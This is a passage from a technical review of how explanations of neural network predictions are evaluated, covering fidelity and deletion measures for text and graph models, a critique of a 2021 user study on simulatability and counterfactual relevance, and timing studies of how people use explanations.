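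Many methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues tested the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of a text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random scores gave 0.058 and 0.330. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that people often read as importance scores, matched the human markings better than LIME did, but removing the words they ranked highest had less effect on the output, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129. LIME may have an advantage here because both it and the measures work by deleting words.

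Researchers still use both measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models after removing some of their attention layers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) checks whether the predicted label changes instead of measuring the change in probability, so its versions of the measures are close to PN and PS.

### Fidelity scores and how to combine them

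On graphs, the usual names for the two measures are fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus. With p(G) for the probability of the predicted class on graph G, and S for the explanation, the probability versions are

- fid₊ = average of p(G) − p(G without S)
- fid₋ = average of p(G) − p(S)

These are ERASER's formulas averaged over many graphs. A high fid₊ indicates necessity, and a low fid₋ indicates sufficiency. Readers have to check each paper's definitions, since *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses "sufficiency" as another name for fid₊.

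*GraphFramEx* combines them into a characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of fid₊ and 1 − fid₋:

characterization = 1 / [w₊/fid₊ + w₋/(1 − fid₋)]

The weights w₊ and w₋ add up to 1, and the user can raise w₊ to favour necessary explanations or w₋ to favour sufficient ones. With equal weights, an explanation with a fid₊ of 0.8 and a fid₋ of 0.4 scores about 0.69. One with a fid₊ of 0.99 and a fid₋ of 0.9 scores only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average of 0.99 and 0.1 (which is 1 − fid₋) would be about 0.55. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) still uses a weighted harmonic mean of this kind.

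The combined score does not show why an explanation fails. Input a scores zero in both two-input models, in one because b is a backup and in the other because b is missing from the explanation. A user who wanted to improve the explanation would have to look at the two scores separately.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these measures run the model on an input with pieces missing. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that this makes the scores unreliable, because a model learns to classify inputs like those in its training data and may behave erratically on anything else. In their example, also from the mutagenicity data, they treat the nitro group as the cause. It has only two edges, whereas the average molecule in the data that Tan and colleagues used has about 31. A network trained only on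 whole molecules may misclassify a two-edge fragment, even if it relies on the nitro group in whole molecules. The correct explanation would then fail the sufficiency test. Deletion can also make an irrelevant part seem necessary, if the output changes only because the remaining molecule is unlike those in the training data.

The method in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises whether the input is a full text, an explanation or a remainder, and changes the model's behaviour only on the incomplete inputs. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. The random words were no better than before as explanations of how the model classifies full texts.

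Deletion tests show how a model behaves on fragments of an input. People usually want to know which parts the model uses on ordinary inputs, and behaviour on fragments is weak evidence about that unless the model treats fragments and ordinary inputs similarly.

### Corrections

Zheng and colleagues' solution is to change less of the graph, which keeps the altered graphs close to real ones. To test necessity, they delete each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1 instead of deleting them all. To test sufficiency, they keep the explanation and also keep each of the other edges with a probability of 0.9. In both tests, they average the results over many random samples.

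Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on datasets with known explanations. They damaged each explanation by deleting up to 90% of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, then measured whether the scores got worse as the damage grew. For the necessity score, the ideal correlation with damage is −1. On the mutagenicity data with one common type of network, the original score had a correlation of −0.19 and the corrected score −1.00. The corrected score reached −0.99 or better in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network. In the eighth, both versions had a correlation of +1.00, so worse explanations got better scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this type of network generalises poorly on that dataset.

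These are strong results on a fairly easy test, since each correlation only requires the score to rank six levels of damage correctly. The test also assumes that the network relies on the pattern known to determine the label, but it may have learned to use something else. The correction also doesn't account for an explanation's size, so, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the whole graph still gets the best possible score on both measures.

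The smaller deletions also make the scores harder to interpret. Each input in the two-input models can stand for an edge. When either input is enough, deleting both always changes the output, so the pair originally scores 1 on necessity. If the researcher deletes each with a probability of 0.1, both disappear once in a hundred trials, and the pair scores 0.01. When the model needs both inputs, a alone originally fails the sufficiency test completely. Under the corrected test, b is kept nine times out of ten, so a scores 0.1, close to the ideal of 0. The corrected scores can still rank explanations, but a researcher can no longer tell from them whether an explanation is sufficient or necessary.

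Another approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *GInX-Eval* (2023) retrains the network on graphs with parts removed and measures how much accuracy falls. The paper does not propose this for routine use because retraining takes so much computation. The retrained network may also have learned to rely on parts that the original ignored. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the existing model, or trains it a little further, and reports better results than earlier measures on several kinds of data. For text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses "soft" versions of ERASER's measures, which keep each word in place but blank out part of its numerical representation, depending on the word's importance score.

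Some researchers change the explanation or the model instead of the test. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes several methods that generate explanations resembling the training graphs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the strictest position, counting a deletion test as valid only if the model's training included inputs altered in the same way. This would rule out the test for most existing models.

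Recent papers still treat the problem as unsolved. The evidence for robust fidelity and for *F-Fidelity* comes from the people who proposed them, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* finds that evaluations often still ignore the problem. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) reports the ordinary fidelity scores but uses them only to compare methods tested in the same way. There is also no neutral way to remove part of an input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) notes that the result depends on what replaces the missing part, and evaluates explanations under several definitions because no single one fully captures the model's behaviour.

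Some of the doubts go beyond unusual inputs. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) cites Azzolin and colleagues, who found that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable and constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity but bases its main evaluation on agreement with explanations that people have marked. This avoids unusual inputs, but it can give an accurate explanation a low score if the network relies on something that people did not mark.

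## The 2021 user study behind the screening conjecture

Fidelity scores describe how a model behaves but don't measure how people respond to an explanation. Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment to learn how simulatability and counterfactual relevance together affect whether people accept an explanation, and they used the results to design their search algorithm. They took the terms System 1 and System 2 from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

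They conjecture that people make a quick System 1 check of simulatability before the effortful System 2 reasoning about counterfactuals. The paper describes the link between these steps in two ways. According to the introduction, people who have rejected an explanation for its low simulatability are "less willing" to look for causes. According to the section on the experiment, people reason about counterfactuals "only after" the explanation has passed the quick check. The second wording is stricter because it rules out counterfactual reasoning about any explanation that fails the check.

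### What participants saw and rated

Liu and colleagues took five papers from the Cora citation network. For each paper, they generated two subgraphs to explain its predicted research area, one with high simulatability and one with low. They then made two reduced versions of each of the ten subgraphs by removing different parts, one with high counterfactual relevance and one with low.

Each test case showed four graphs: the large graph around the paper, the explaining subgraph and the two reduced versions, with dashed lines for the removed edges. Each node's colour showed the research area the network predicted for it. A bar chart beside each graph showed the probabilities the network gave to the seven research areas when it ran on that graph, so participants could see every output they had to judge.

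To avoid bias, the researchers presented the survey as an evaluation of a graph-based search engine and did not mention the two measures. They recruited people who had used Google Scholar and did not take part themselves. Each participant received two practice cases and saw the two reduced versions in random order. The researchers discarded one set of responses in which every answer was the same, leaving ten people who each rated all ten subgraphs.

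After each case, participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Simulatability: how well does the explaining subgraph reproduce the prediction from the large graph?
- First removal: how important was the part missing from the first reduced version in producing the explaining subgraph's bar chart?
- Second removal: how important was the part missing from the second reduced version?
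- Acceptance: how far would you accept the probabilities if they came from the explaining subgraph instead of the large graph?

The labels on the scale were confusing, since 2 meant "little" and 4 meant "a little", but participants could probably tell the intended order from the numbers.

Liu and colleagues report three main results, based on 100 ratings for each question. First, the effects of simulatability and counterfactual relevance on acceptance depended on each other (interaction p < 0.00001), and acceptance was highest when both were high. Second, people accepted low-simulatability subgraphs less than high-simulatability ones (t = −6.4). With 50 ratings in each group, that t-value corresponds to a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Third, people judged the removed part with higher counterfactual relevance to be the more convincing cause (p < 0.01), whether the subgraph's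 simulatability was high or low.

The ratings don't fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the study showed the two measures can represent perceived quality based on two cognitive processes, quick screening and effortful deliberation.

### Ratings do not reveal order or speed

One would expect this interaction whether or not people screened explanations by simulatability. In the loan model, income matters only if debt is low, so the two conditions interact strongly. But no one could tell from a table of approvals and refusals whether the program checks income first, debt first or both at once.

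The same is true of people's ratings. Someone might study all four graphs for a minute, consider both measures together and accept only explanations that do well on both. Their ratings would show an interaction even though they did no screening. Finding that simulatability had more influence than counterfactual relevance would not show screening either, since people can give one measure more weight without considering it first.

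To learn about order and speed, the researchers would have needed to record what people did before they answered. They report no response times and did not put participants under time pressure. They cite earlier work on reaction times, but as a reason to keep the subgraphs small.

The procedure also imposed much of the sequence that the conjecture describes. The paper lists the simulatability question first, then the two about removed parts, and reports no variation in that order. Participants had to answer the questions about removed parts for every subgraph, even those they would have rejected immediately. If people skip counterfactual reasoning after a failed first check, this study gave them no opportunity to do so.

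### What the questions measured

For the simulatability question, participants saw the network's output for both the large graph and the subgraph, and judged how alike the two bar charts were. This is not forward simulation, which requires a person to predict an output. A person can compare the charts quickly without using the links between papers, so a fast answer would have shown only that the comparison is quick.

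The questions about removed parts have a similar limitation. Participants did not have to imagine a counterfactual, because the charts showed them the output after each removal. They could compare each of these charts with the one for the explaining subgraph and rate the removal with the bigger change as more important. The third result still shows that people treat a large change in the output as a sign of a cause, which they might not have done.

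The acceptance question is the most serious problem, since the two main claims about acceptance depend on it. Liu and colleagues interpret the answers as overall acceptance of the explanation, based on its simulatability and on how plausible the causes are. But participants were asked only whether they would accept probabilities computed on the subgraph instead of the large graph, with no mention of causes or removed parts. The natural way to answer is to compare the same two bar charts used in the simulatability question. Some of the link between simulatability and acceptance therefore comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

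A participant might also accept the subgraph's probabilities for a reason unrelated to explanation. Suppose the network classifies a paper as "theory" when given the large graph and as "neural networks" when given the subgraph, and the participant thinks "neural networks" is the better answer. The subgraph has low simulatability, but a participant who believes they are evaluating a search engine could reasonably give it a 5.

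### How did acceptance ratings get a relevance condition?

Each participant gave one acceptance rating per subgraph while viewing both of its reduced versions. Simulatability is a property of the subgraph, so the ratings can be divided into high and low simulatability groups. But counterfactual relevance depends on both the subgraph and the reduced version, and every subgraph had one high-relevance version and one low-relevance version. It is therefore unclear whether a rating of 4, for example, counts as acceptance under high or low relevance.

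The paper shows histograms of the acceptance ratings for all four combinations of high and low simulatability and relevance, but it does not explain how the researchers divided the ratings among them. They cannot have counted each rating twice, once under each relevance condition, because the reported interaction is very strong. Counting twice would have made the high-relevance and low-relevance histograms identical and the interaction exactly zero.

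They might have classified each whole subgraph by the relevance of its reduced versions, for example by averaging it. A typical condition would then have only two or three subgraphs, and their other features could explain any difference in acceptance. Or they might have used participants' own ratings of the removed parts, but then a person who tends to give high scores would seem both to find the causes convincing and to accept the explanation.

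The missing rule matters more because the reported effect is so large. If each of the four conditions contained 25 independent ratings, a p-value below 0.00001 would require the effect of relevance on acceptance to differ by about 1.9 standard deviations between low and high simulatability. That would be a remarkably large difference for a question that does not mention counterfactuals. The interaction is the study's main evidence that the two measures work together, but readers cannot tell what it means without the rule.

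### Results that fit strict screening badly

Participants favoured the removed part with higher relevance as the better cause at both levels of simulatability. This conflicts with the strict wording of the conjecture, under which people do not reason about counterfactuals once an explanation has failed the quick check. They should then have no preference between the removed parts of a low-simulatability subgraph.

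Participants may have made this comparison only because the survey required it, so the result does not refute screening. But if so, the study also does not show whether people reason about counterfactuals when nobody asks them to.

Liu and colleagues add that the presented cause is less convincing when simulatability is low. This would fit the weaker wording, but the histograms they cite as evidence show acceptance of the subgraph's probabilities, not ratings of the cause.

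In the low-simulatability subgraphs, a removal can also score highly on relevance by moving the output back towards the original. A participant would then see a reduced version that matched the large graph better than the explanation did. The paper does not report how many high-relevance removals did this.

Participants also sometimes accepted explanations with low simulatability, which is the other awkward result for the conjecture. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "in-depth analysis of the cases". If they are right, some people analysed an explanation in depth after it should have failed the quick check, and changed their verdict as a result. That would contradict the strict wording of the conjecture but not the weaker one, under which failing the check only makes further thought less likely.

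However, the paper offers no direct evidence of in-depth analysis, such as timings or comments from participants. These people may simply have misread the charts or preferred the subgraph's prediction. Or the subgraph may have looked simulatable to them despite its low computed score, and so passed the quick check. If they also rated these subgraphs as reproducing the prediction well when answering the simulatability question, their acceptance would not count against the screening conjecture. The paper reports no analysis that uses those answers.

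### Is simulatability necessary for acceptance?

The charts of the study's results include acceptance ratings of 4 and 5 for low-simulatability subgraphs, so high simulatability is not strictly necessary for acceptance. The caption to one chart says that low simulatability does not prohibit such ratings, but the caption to the whole set calls simulatability "necessary but not sufficient" for acceptance, and the text calls high simulatability a prerequisite. The introduction says more accurately that low simulatability can prevent people from adopting an explanation but does not always do so.

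For these ten subgraphs, people gave lower average acceptance ratings when simulatability was low. This tendency does not establish that simulatability is necessary for acceptance, a distinction that affects the choice of explanation method. When Liu and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets, they cited the user study as grounds for excluding the gradient method, and treated both it and the balanced variant of their own algorithm as infeasible because of low simulatability. Those two methods had the best counterfactual relevance on six of the nine datasets. Their high relevance would be worthless to users if simulatability were strictly necessary for acceptance, but if low simulatability only makes acceptance less likely, a user who mainly wants to find a cause might still prefer one of them.

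### One hundred ratings are not one hundred observations

The study has 100 acceptance ratings, but they come from ten people and ten subgraphs. Ratings tend to be alike when they share a subgraph, because everyone is responding to the same charts, or a rater, because some people are more generous than others. Each additional rating of a subgraph therefore adds less information than a rating of a new subgraph would.

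A standard correction from survey research shows how much this matters. If each subgraph has m ratings and any two ratings of the same subgraph have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The paper doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.3, the 100 ratings would be equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, independent ones. The t-value for the effect of simulatability would be divided by the square root of 3.7, falling from 6.4 to about 3.3.

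| Assumed correlation | Effective number of ratings | Approximate t-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2.7 |

With ten subgraphs as the units of analysis, a t-value of 3.3 gives a p-value of about 0.01, whereas the paper describes its p-value as almost zero. The effect of simulatability on acceptance would probably still be significant after this correction, but the evidence for it would be far weaker. These rough figures do not account for the similarity between ratings by the same person or for the pairing of the subgraphs, one high and one low for each paper. An analysis that used the pairing might be more precise, because it would compare two explanations of the same prediction.

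Using few test items also limits how far a result generalises. Wolsiefer, writing about psychological tests of implicit attitudes, warns that if an analysis ignores variation between items, its conclusions apply to other people only if they see exactly the same items. A significant result may then fail to replicate with a different but comparable set. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers seldom allow for the sampling of items, despite numerous warnings. The usual remedy is a statistical model that treats both the participants and the items as samples from larger groups. But under any analysis, a sample of five papers can show little about how explanations of classifications vary across the 2,708 papers in Cora.

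### Later work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the user study or a direct test of the conjecture. Later researchers have taken more interest in the algorithm. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) lists as a limitation of GNN-MOExp that its counterfactuals must be smaller versions of the explanation.

This restriction also limits what the user study can show about counterfactual reasoning, because participants considered only removals. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives an example of what a method that only removes edges can miss. A network predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, but it would have predicted a higher risk of an allergic reaction if the data had also included an interaction between A and drug C. A doctor whose patient already takes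 C would want to know this, and removing edges could not reveal it. People might also find it easier or harder to think about an added edge than a removed one.

Some later studies have asked people about graph explanations, but with different aims. *GraphXAIN* (2024) surveyed 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to compare written narratives with an existing explanation method on qualities such as satisfaction and convincingness. *GnnXemplar* (2025) showed the same explanations as text and as subgraphs to 60 people, who preferred the text in 200 of 300 choices. Each person made five choices, so the choices are no more independent than Liu and colleagues' ratings. But the paper also reports that 45 of the 60 people chose text more often and 15 chose the subgraph more often. A majority that large would be very unlikely if people had no preference, so the finding does not depend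 on treating each choice as a separate observation.

*GnnXemplar* also deliberately included one small, simple subgraph, and for that question the preference for text was not statistically significant. This suggests that graph size affects how people respond. Liu and colleagues used only small subgraphs, so screening might work differently with larger ones, where even the first check could take effort.

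### What the conjecture predicts

The conjecture makes predictions about people's ratings and response times that an experiment could check. Suppose the quick check takes 5 seconds and counterfactual reasoning takes another 15. Under strict screening, people take 5 seconds to reject an explanation that fails the check, whatever its counterfactual relevance. They spend 20 seconds on one that passes, and its relevance affects their rating. They will also reject some of these for low relevance, but only after the full 20 seconds. The prediction of fast rejection therefore applies only to low-simulatability explanations, and relevance should affect neither how long people spend on them nor how they rate them.

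Under the weaker wording, some low-simulatability explanations pass. Suppose 20% of low-simulatability explanations and 90% of high-simulatability ones pass, and that high relevance adds one point to the rating of any explanation that passes.

| | Low simulatability | High simulatability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that pass the quick check | 20% | 90% |
| Average time | 8 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
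| Average effect of relevance on the rating | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

The numbers are invented, but the link between the last two rows is a real prediction. If people go on to the second step more often, they should take longer and relevance should matter more. The weaker version also predicts that people who accept a low-simulatability explanation after in-depth analysis will take much longer than people who reject one. Response times from the 2021 study would have tested this directly.

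Time pressure provides another test. With a limit of 10 seconds, people in this example could finish the quick check but not the counterfactual reasoning, so only simulatability would affect their ratings. Real people vary in speed, so a deadline should weaken the effect of relevance more than the effect of simulatability.

This result alone would not establish screening. Relevance might simply take longer to read from the display, because participants have to find the removed edges and compare more charts. A deadline would then weaken its effect even if people always examined both measures. Response times without a deadline help to separate the possibilities:

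| How people judge explanations | Time spent when simulatability is low | Effect of a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They screen by simulatability | Shorter than when it is high | Weakens relevance more |
| They consider both measures, equally quickly | About the same | Weakens both similarly |
| They consider both measures, but relevance takes longer | About the same | Weakens relevance more |

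Only the screening conjecture predicts both that people will spend less time on explanations with low simulatability and that a deadline will reduce the influence of relevance more than that of simulatability. If both predictions held, the results would show that people work in stages and often stop after the first. They would not show whether those stages correspond to System 1 and System 2, which is a separate psychological question.

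A better experiment would also hide the network's output until participants had predicted it from the explanation, so that they would start by simulating the network. Each participant should see only one reduced version of a given subgraph, so that every acceptance rating belongs to one relevance condition. The reduced version could stay hidden until the participant clicks to open it. If low simulatability makes people less willing to look for causes, they should click less often after an explanation that didn't help them predict the output.

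## How long people take to simulate a model and to reason about changes

Under the screening conjecture, people should judge simulatability faster than they reason about counterfactuals. Liu and colleagues recorded no times, but other researchers have. Narayanan and colleagues timed people on one task, verifying a suggested output against an explanation, and proposed trying others. A year later, largely the same team (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) timed people on three tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*: simulating a system's output, verifying a suggested output, and judging whether a change to the input would make a difference.

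### The rules and the questions

The explanations in both studies were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Participants learned that a machine-learning system had worked out what various aliens like to eat. In fact the researchers wrote the rules by hand, so that they could control the length and wording. Here is an example from Lage and colleagues, with commas added:

- calm, or nodding and sunny → spices, or vegetables and grains
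- rainy and grumpy, or calm → dairy or vegetables

Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day, so that the first rule applies. Questions in the style of the experiment would be:

- Simulation: "What would satisfy the alien?" Spices would, and so would vegetables with grains.
- Verification: "Would cinnamon satisfy the alien?" Yes, because cinnamon is a spice.
- Counterfactual: "If it were rainy instead of sunny, would the alien's satisfaction with cinnamon change?" Yes, because the second rule now applies and the alien wants dairy or vegetables.

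If the suggested food were apples, the answer to the counterfactual question would be no even though the system's own output would change, because apples satisfy neither rule. A participant therefore had to judge the same food before and after the change.

Both studies also had a medical version, with symptoms in place of moods and weather, and drugs in place of food. The logic was the same, but a mistake seemed more serious. Both versions were about aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't help, and each question introduced a new alien so that participants couldn't reuse earlier answers.

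Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from 452 of them. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and analysed data from 367. Nearly everyone they excluded had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who are fairly good at following rules, and a less selected group would probably be slower or make more mistakes. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed.

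### What makes an explanation slow to use

Each study varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments: the length of the explanation, the number of new concepts, and how often the observed conditions appeared in the rules. A new concept is an intermediate idea that the reader has to work out first. In one example from Narayanan and colleagues, a rule defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule recommends food for a windy weekend. A reader who sees that the alien is coughing has to use the definition to find the rule that applies. The researchers could also leave the concept unnamed by writing "checking the news or coughing" in place of "windy".

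The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time. The 2018 figures are for verification alone, and the 2019 figures combine all three tasks.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, recipes | 2018, medical | 2019, recipes | 2019, medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
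| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time per unit, and their effect was significant in all four columns. Repetition had a significant effect in only one. People were faster with the longer rules that spelled each concept out, although both teams had expected named concepts to save time. With a named concept, the reader has to find and combine two lines, which may take longer than reading one long line.

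Complexity had less effect on accuracy. In the 2018 medical version, extra lines made people slightly less accurate and extra concepts made them slightly more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues, citing Kahneman, suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully. The gain from extra concepts did not recur in 2019, when no kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The suggestion still matters for the screening conjecture, because it implies that careful thinking depends on how hard the explanation is to read, not on whether the reader is considering a counterfactual.

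### Counterfactual questions against simulation

Lage and colleagues compared the tasks directly in six experiments, and the next table shows how each task differed from simulation. The accuracy column gives the odds of a correct counterfactual answer divided by the odds of a correct simulation answer, calculated from the published coefficients. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

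| Experiment | Extra seconds, verification | Extra seconds, counterfactual | Odds of being correct, counterfactual | Extra difficulty, counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length, recipes | 4.1 | 13.7 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Length, medical | 10.5 | 21.0 | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| New concepts, recipes | 15.4 | 19.9 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| New concepts, medical | 16.3 | 8.6 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Repetition, recipes | 13.7 | 16.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
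| Repetition, medical | 13.0 | 20.3 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Counterfactual questions took longer, produced more errors and felt harder in every experiment. After a correction for the number of tests, the differences in time and accuracy were significant in five of the six, and the difference in difficulty was significant in all six. The exception for time and accuracy was the medical experiment on new concepts. (In their text, Lage and colleagues name the recipe version as the exception for time. The text and the tables swap the two domains at several other points too, and the labels here follow the tables.)

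If people answered 95% of simulation questions correctly, these odds mean they would answer between 78% and 93% of counterfactual questions correctly. That is a poor result for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The difference in time is harder to interpret. On a simple average over the six experiments, participants took 16.7 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation, but they also took 12.2 seconds longer on verification, which involves no counterfactual. Most of the gap could therefore come from having to check a suggested food or drug. The participant has to look up its category and compare it with the rule, whereas Lage and colleagues scored simulation answers by category. Verification is the fairer comparison because it has the same yes-or-no format and also supplies a recommendation. Counterfactual questions took only 4.5 seconds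 longer than verification on average, and in the medical experiment on new concepts they were faster by nearly 8 seconds. Lage and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison.

Difficulty ratings followed a different pattern from response times. Participants rated verification only about 0.1 points harder than simulation on average, and the difference was never significant, but they rated counterfactual questions about 0.75 points harder. People can evidently spend an extra 12 seconds on a task without finding it much harder, so response time is an imperfect measure of effort. The ratings and errors are better evidence that counterfactual questions are demanding than the response times are.

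The times also cover only correct answers. People got more counterfactual questions wrong, so the comparison leaves out more of those attempts, which may have been rushed guesses or long struggles. The researchers subtracted each person's average time before the analysis, so the results give differences in seconds but not how long a simulation took.

### Two experiments with the opposite result for time

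*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) does give the total times. Its 271 participants were shown a group of five friends who had each rated ten restaurants, and a system that picked one restaurant for the group. One version picked the restaurant with the highest total rating. Participants predicted the system's choice in a new case, selected a change that would alter its choice, or judged whether a given choice was correct. They saw no explanation, a written one, or a written one with a chart.

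| Explanation | Simulation, seconds | Counterfactual, seconds | Simulation, correct | Counterfactual, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.5 | 113.2 | 73% | 52% |
| Text | 58.5 | 114.3 | 81% | 54% |
| Text and chart | 48.4 | 111.6 | 74% | 53% |

Counterfactual questions took about twice as long. Waterschoot and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, but in the group without an explanation it is about six standard errors if the two sets of times are treated as independent. An attention check on the page with the first counterfactual question may have added a few seconds.

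People may have taken longer on counterfactual questions because they had to run several simulations in a row. Someone choosing among four possible changes may have to work out the system's choice under each one until they find a change that alters it. If so, counterfactual questions require more simulation but not necessarily a different kind of reasoning. The difference in time was also about as large for people who had no explanation to look through.

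In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's output by hand and then to give the output for a slightly changed input. Each person did this for a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) and a small neural network. The researchers analysed results from 930 people, who spent much less time on the changed input than on the original with all three models.

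The order of the questions explains a good deal of this. The changed input always came second, so participants had already simulated the model on the original input. For the regression and the neural network, their earlier calculations also stayed on the screen. Some people may have guessed with the neural network, since 60% simulated the original input correctly but only 54% were right about the changed one, which was not significantly better than chance. Guessing can't explain the results for decision trees, where 77% were right on each question. Someone who has just traced a path through a tree can often see where a small change to the input would lead to a different path.

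A counterfactual question can take more or less time than simulation, depending on how much simulation the person still has to do. Lage and colleagues' participants had to work out both the original case and the changed one, whereas Slack and colleagues' participants started with the original case already worked out.

### Fast and slow ways to do either task

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) provide evidence against a neat division between quick simulation and slow counterfactual reasoning. They asked 24 students to think aloud while using explanations of models that classified wines or mushrooms. Each explanation was either a decision tree or a list of weights to multiply by the item's attributes.

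Some students predicted an output from weights by multiplying and adding, at least roughly. Others ignored the numbers and went by which bars on the screen looked high. To change an output, some calculated how far to move an attribute, while others took the shortcut of repeating a change they had made in an earlier trial. With a tree, students usually predicted the output by following the branches one threshold at a time. For the counterfactual task, some just moved the first attribute in the tree across its threshold, which is less work than tracing the whole path.

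Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer model of how people choose among these methods by weighing the chance of being right against the time needed. In this model, a prediction from weights takes longer when the evidence is closely balanced. Balance is measured by dividing the absolute value of the total by the sum of the absolute values of the contributions. Contributions of +5, +4 and −1 give 8/10, or 0.8, which leads to a quick decision. Contributions of +5 and −4 give 1/9, or about 0.11, which leads to a slow one. One student also said that totals near zero were hard to decide.

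In the main experiment, with 340 people, counterfactual answers were again less accurate than predictions. People thus did worse on counterfactual questions in three studies, leaving aside Slack and colleagues' design, where the simulation came first.

### What the times mean for screening

The slower and harder counterfactual task fits the conjecture, but it isn't evidence that people reason counterfactually second, or only after approving of an explanation. As in Liu and colleagues' study, participants had to answer every question in an order the researchers chose. Lage and colleagues do infer from their results that participants probably simulated first in the verification and counterfactual tasks. But participants would have done so because the answer depended on it, whether or not they thought the explanation was any good. The rules also always gave the system's exact output, so no explanation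 could have failed a check of simulatability.

The larger problem is that the first step, simulating the model, appears to be slow. Lage and colleagues found that each new concept added about 6 seconds, with similar trends in all three tasks. If that figure holds for simulation alone, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, so simulating the system with five concepts took at least that long. Waterschoot and colleagues' participants took about 50 seconds, and some of Slack and colleagues' participants took more than 30 minutes to simulate a neural network. This is deliberate rule-following, which is hard to call automatic. Lage and colleagues also found in pilot studies that time pressure made people much less accurate.

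The explanations in Liu and colleagues' study were harder to work through than a four-node graph with a bar chart beside it, so people may well have made a quick first judgement. But they would have done so by comparing two charts or going on a general impression. If people do screen explanations, the first step is probably easier than forward simulation, so a measure of how well people can simulate a model might not predict which explanations pass.

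Eye-tracking could show what people examine first, but the recent evidence is limited. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the gaze of 16 people who used a scheduling tool with and without explanations. They spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the area containing the tool's advice when it included explanations and 18.8% when it did not, a significant difference. However, people look longer at an area with more text, and the figures do not distinguish checking the advice from thinking about alternatives.

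People may also skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers had assumed that participants would look at every explanation with equal care, but found that participants often did not read them in detail. The researchers ask whether people would read more closely when the AI's suggestion contradicts their own first choice. If so, people would do the quick check on the output before reading the explanation, and read on only if they disagreed with the AI.

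## Whether counterfactual thinking is slow and what deliberation changes

According to the screening conjecture, when people judge an explanation, counterfactual reasoning takes effort, comes after a quick check of simulatability, and happens only if the explanation passes that check. The first claim could be true without the others. People might find counterfactual reasoning hard and still do it first, or do it second for every explanation, including those they have already decided to reject. The timing experiments provide evidence mainly about effort. Liu and colleagues drew on a general psychological theory of thinking for the rest of the conjecture.

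### Two kinds of thinking

A standard puzzle shows the difference between System 1 and System 2, terms Liu and colleagues took from Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer, 5 cents, seems to require calculation.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, describe Kahneman's account and their own as "default-interventionist". Fast thinking supplies a default answer, which slow thinking may or may not change. The screening conjecture similarly has a fast step first and sometimes a slow step after it.

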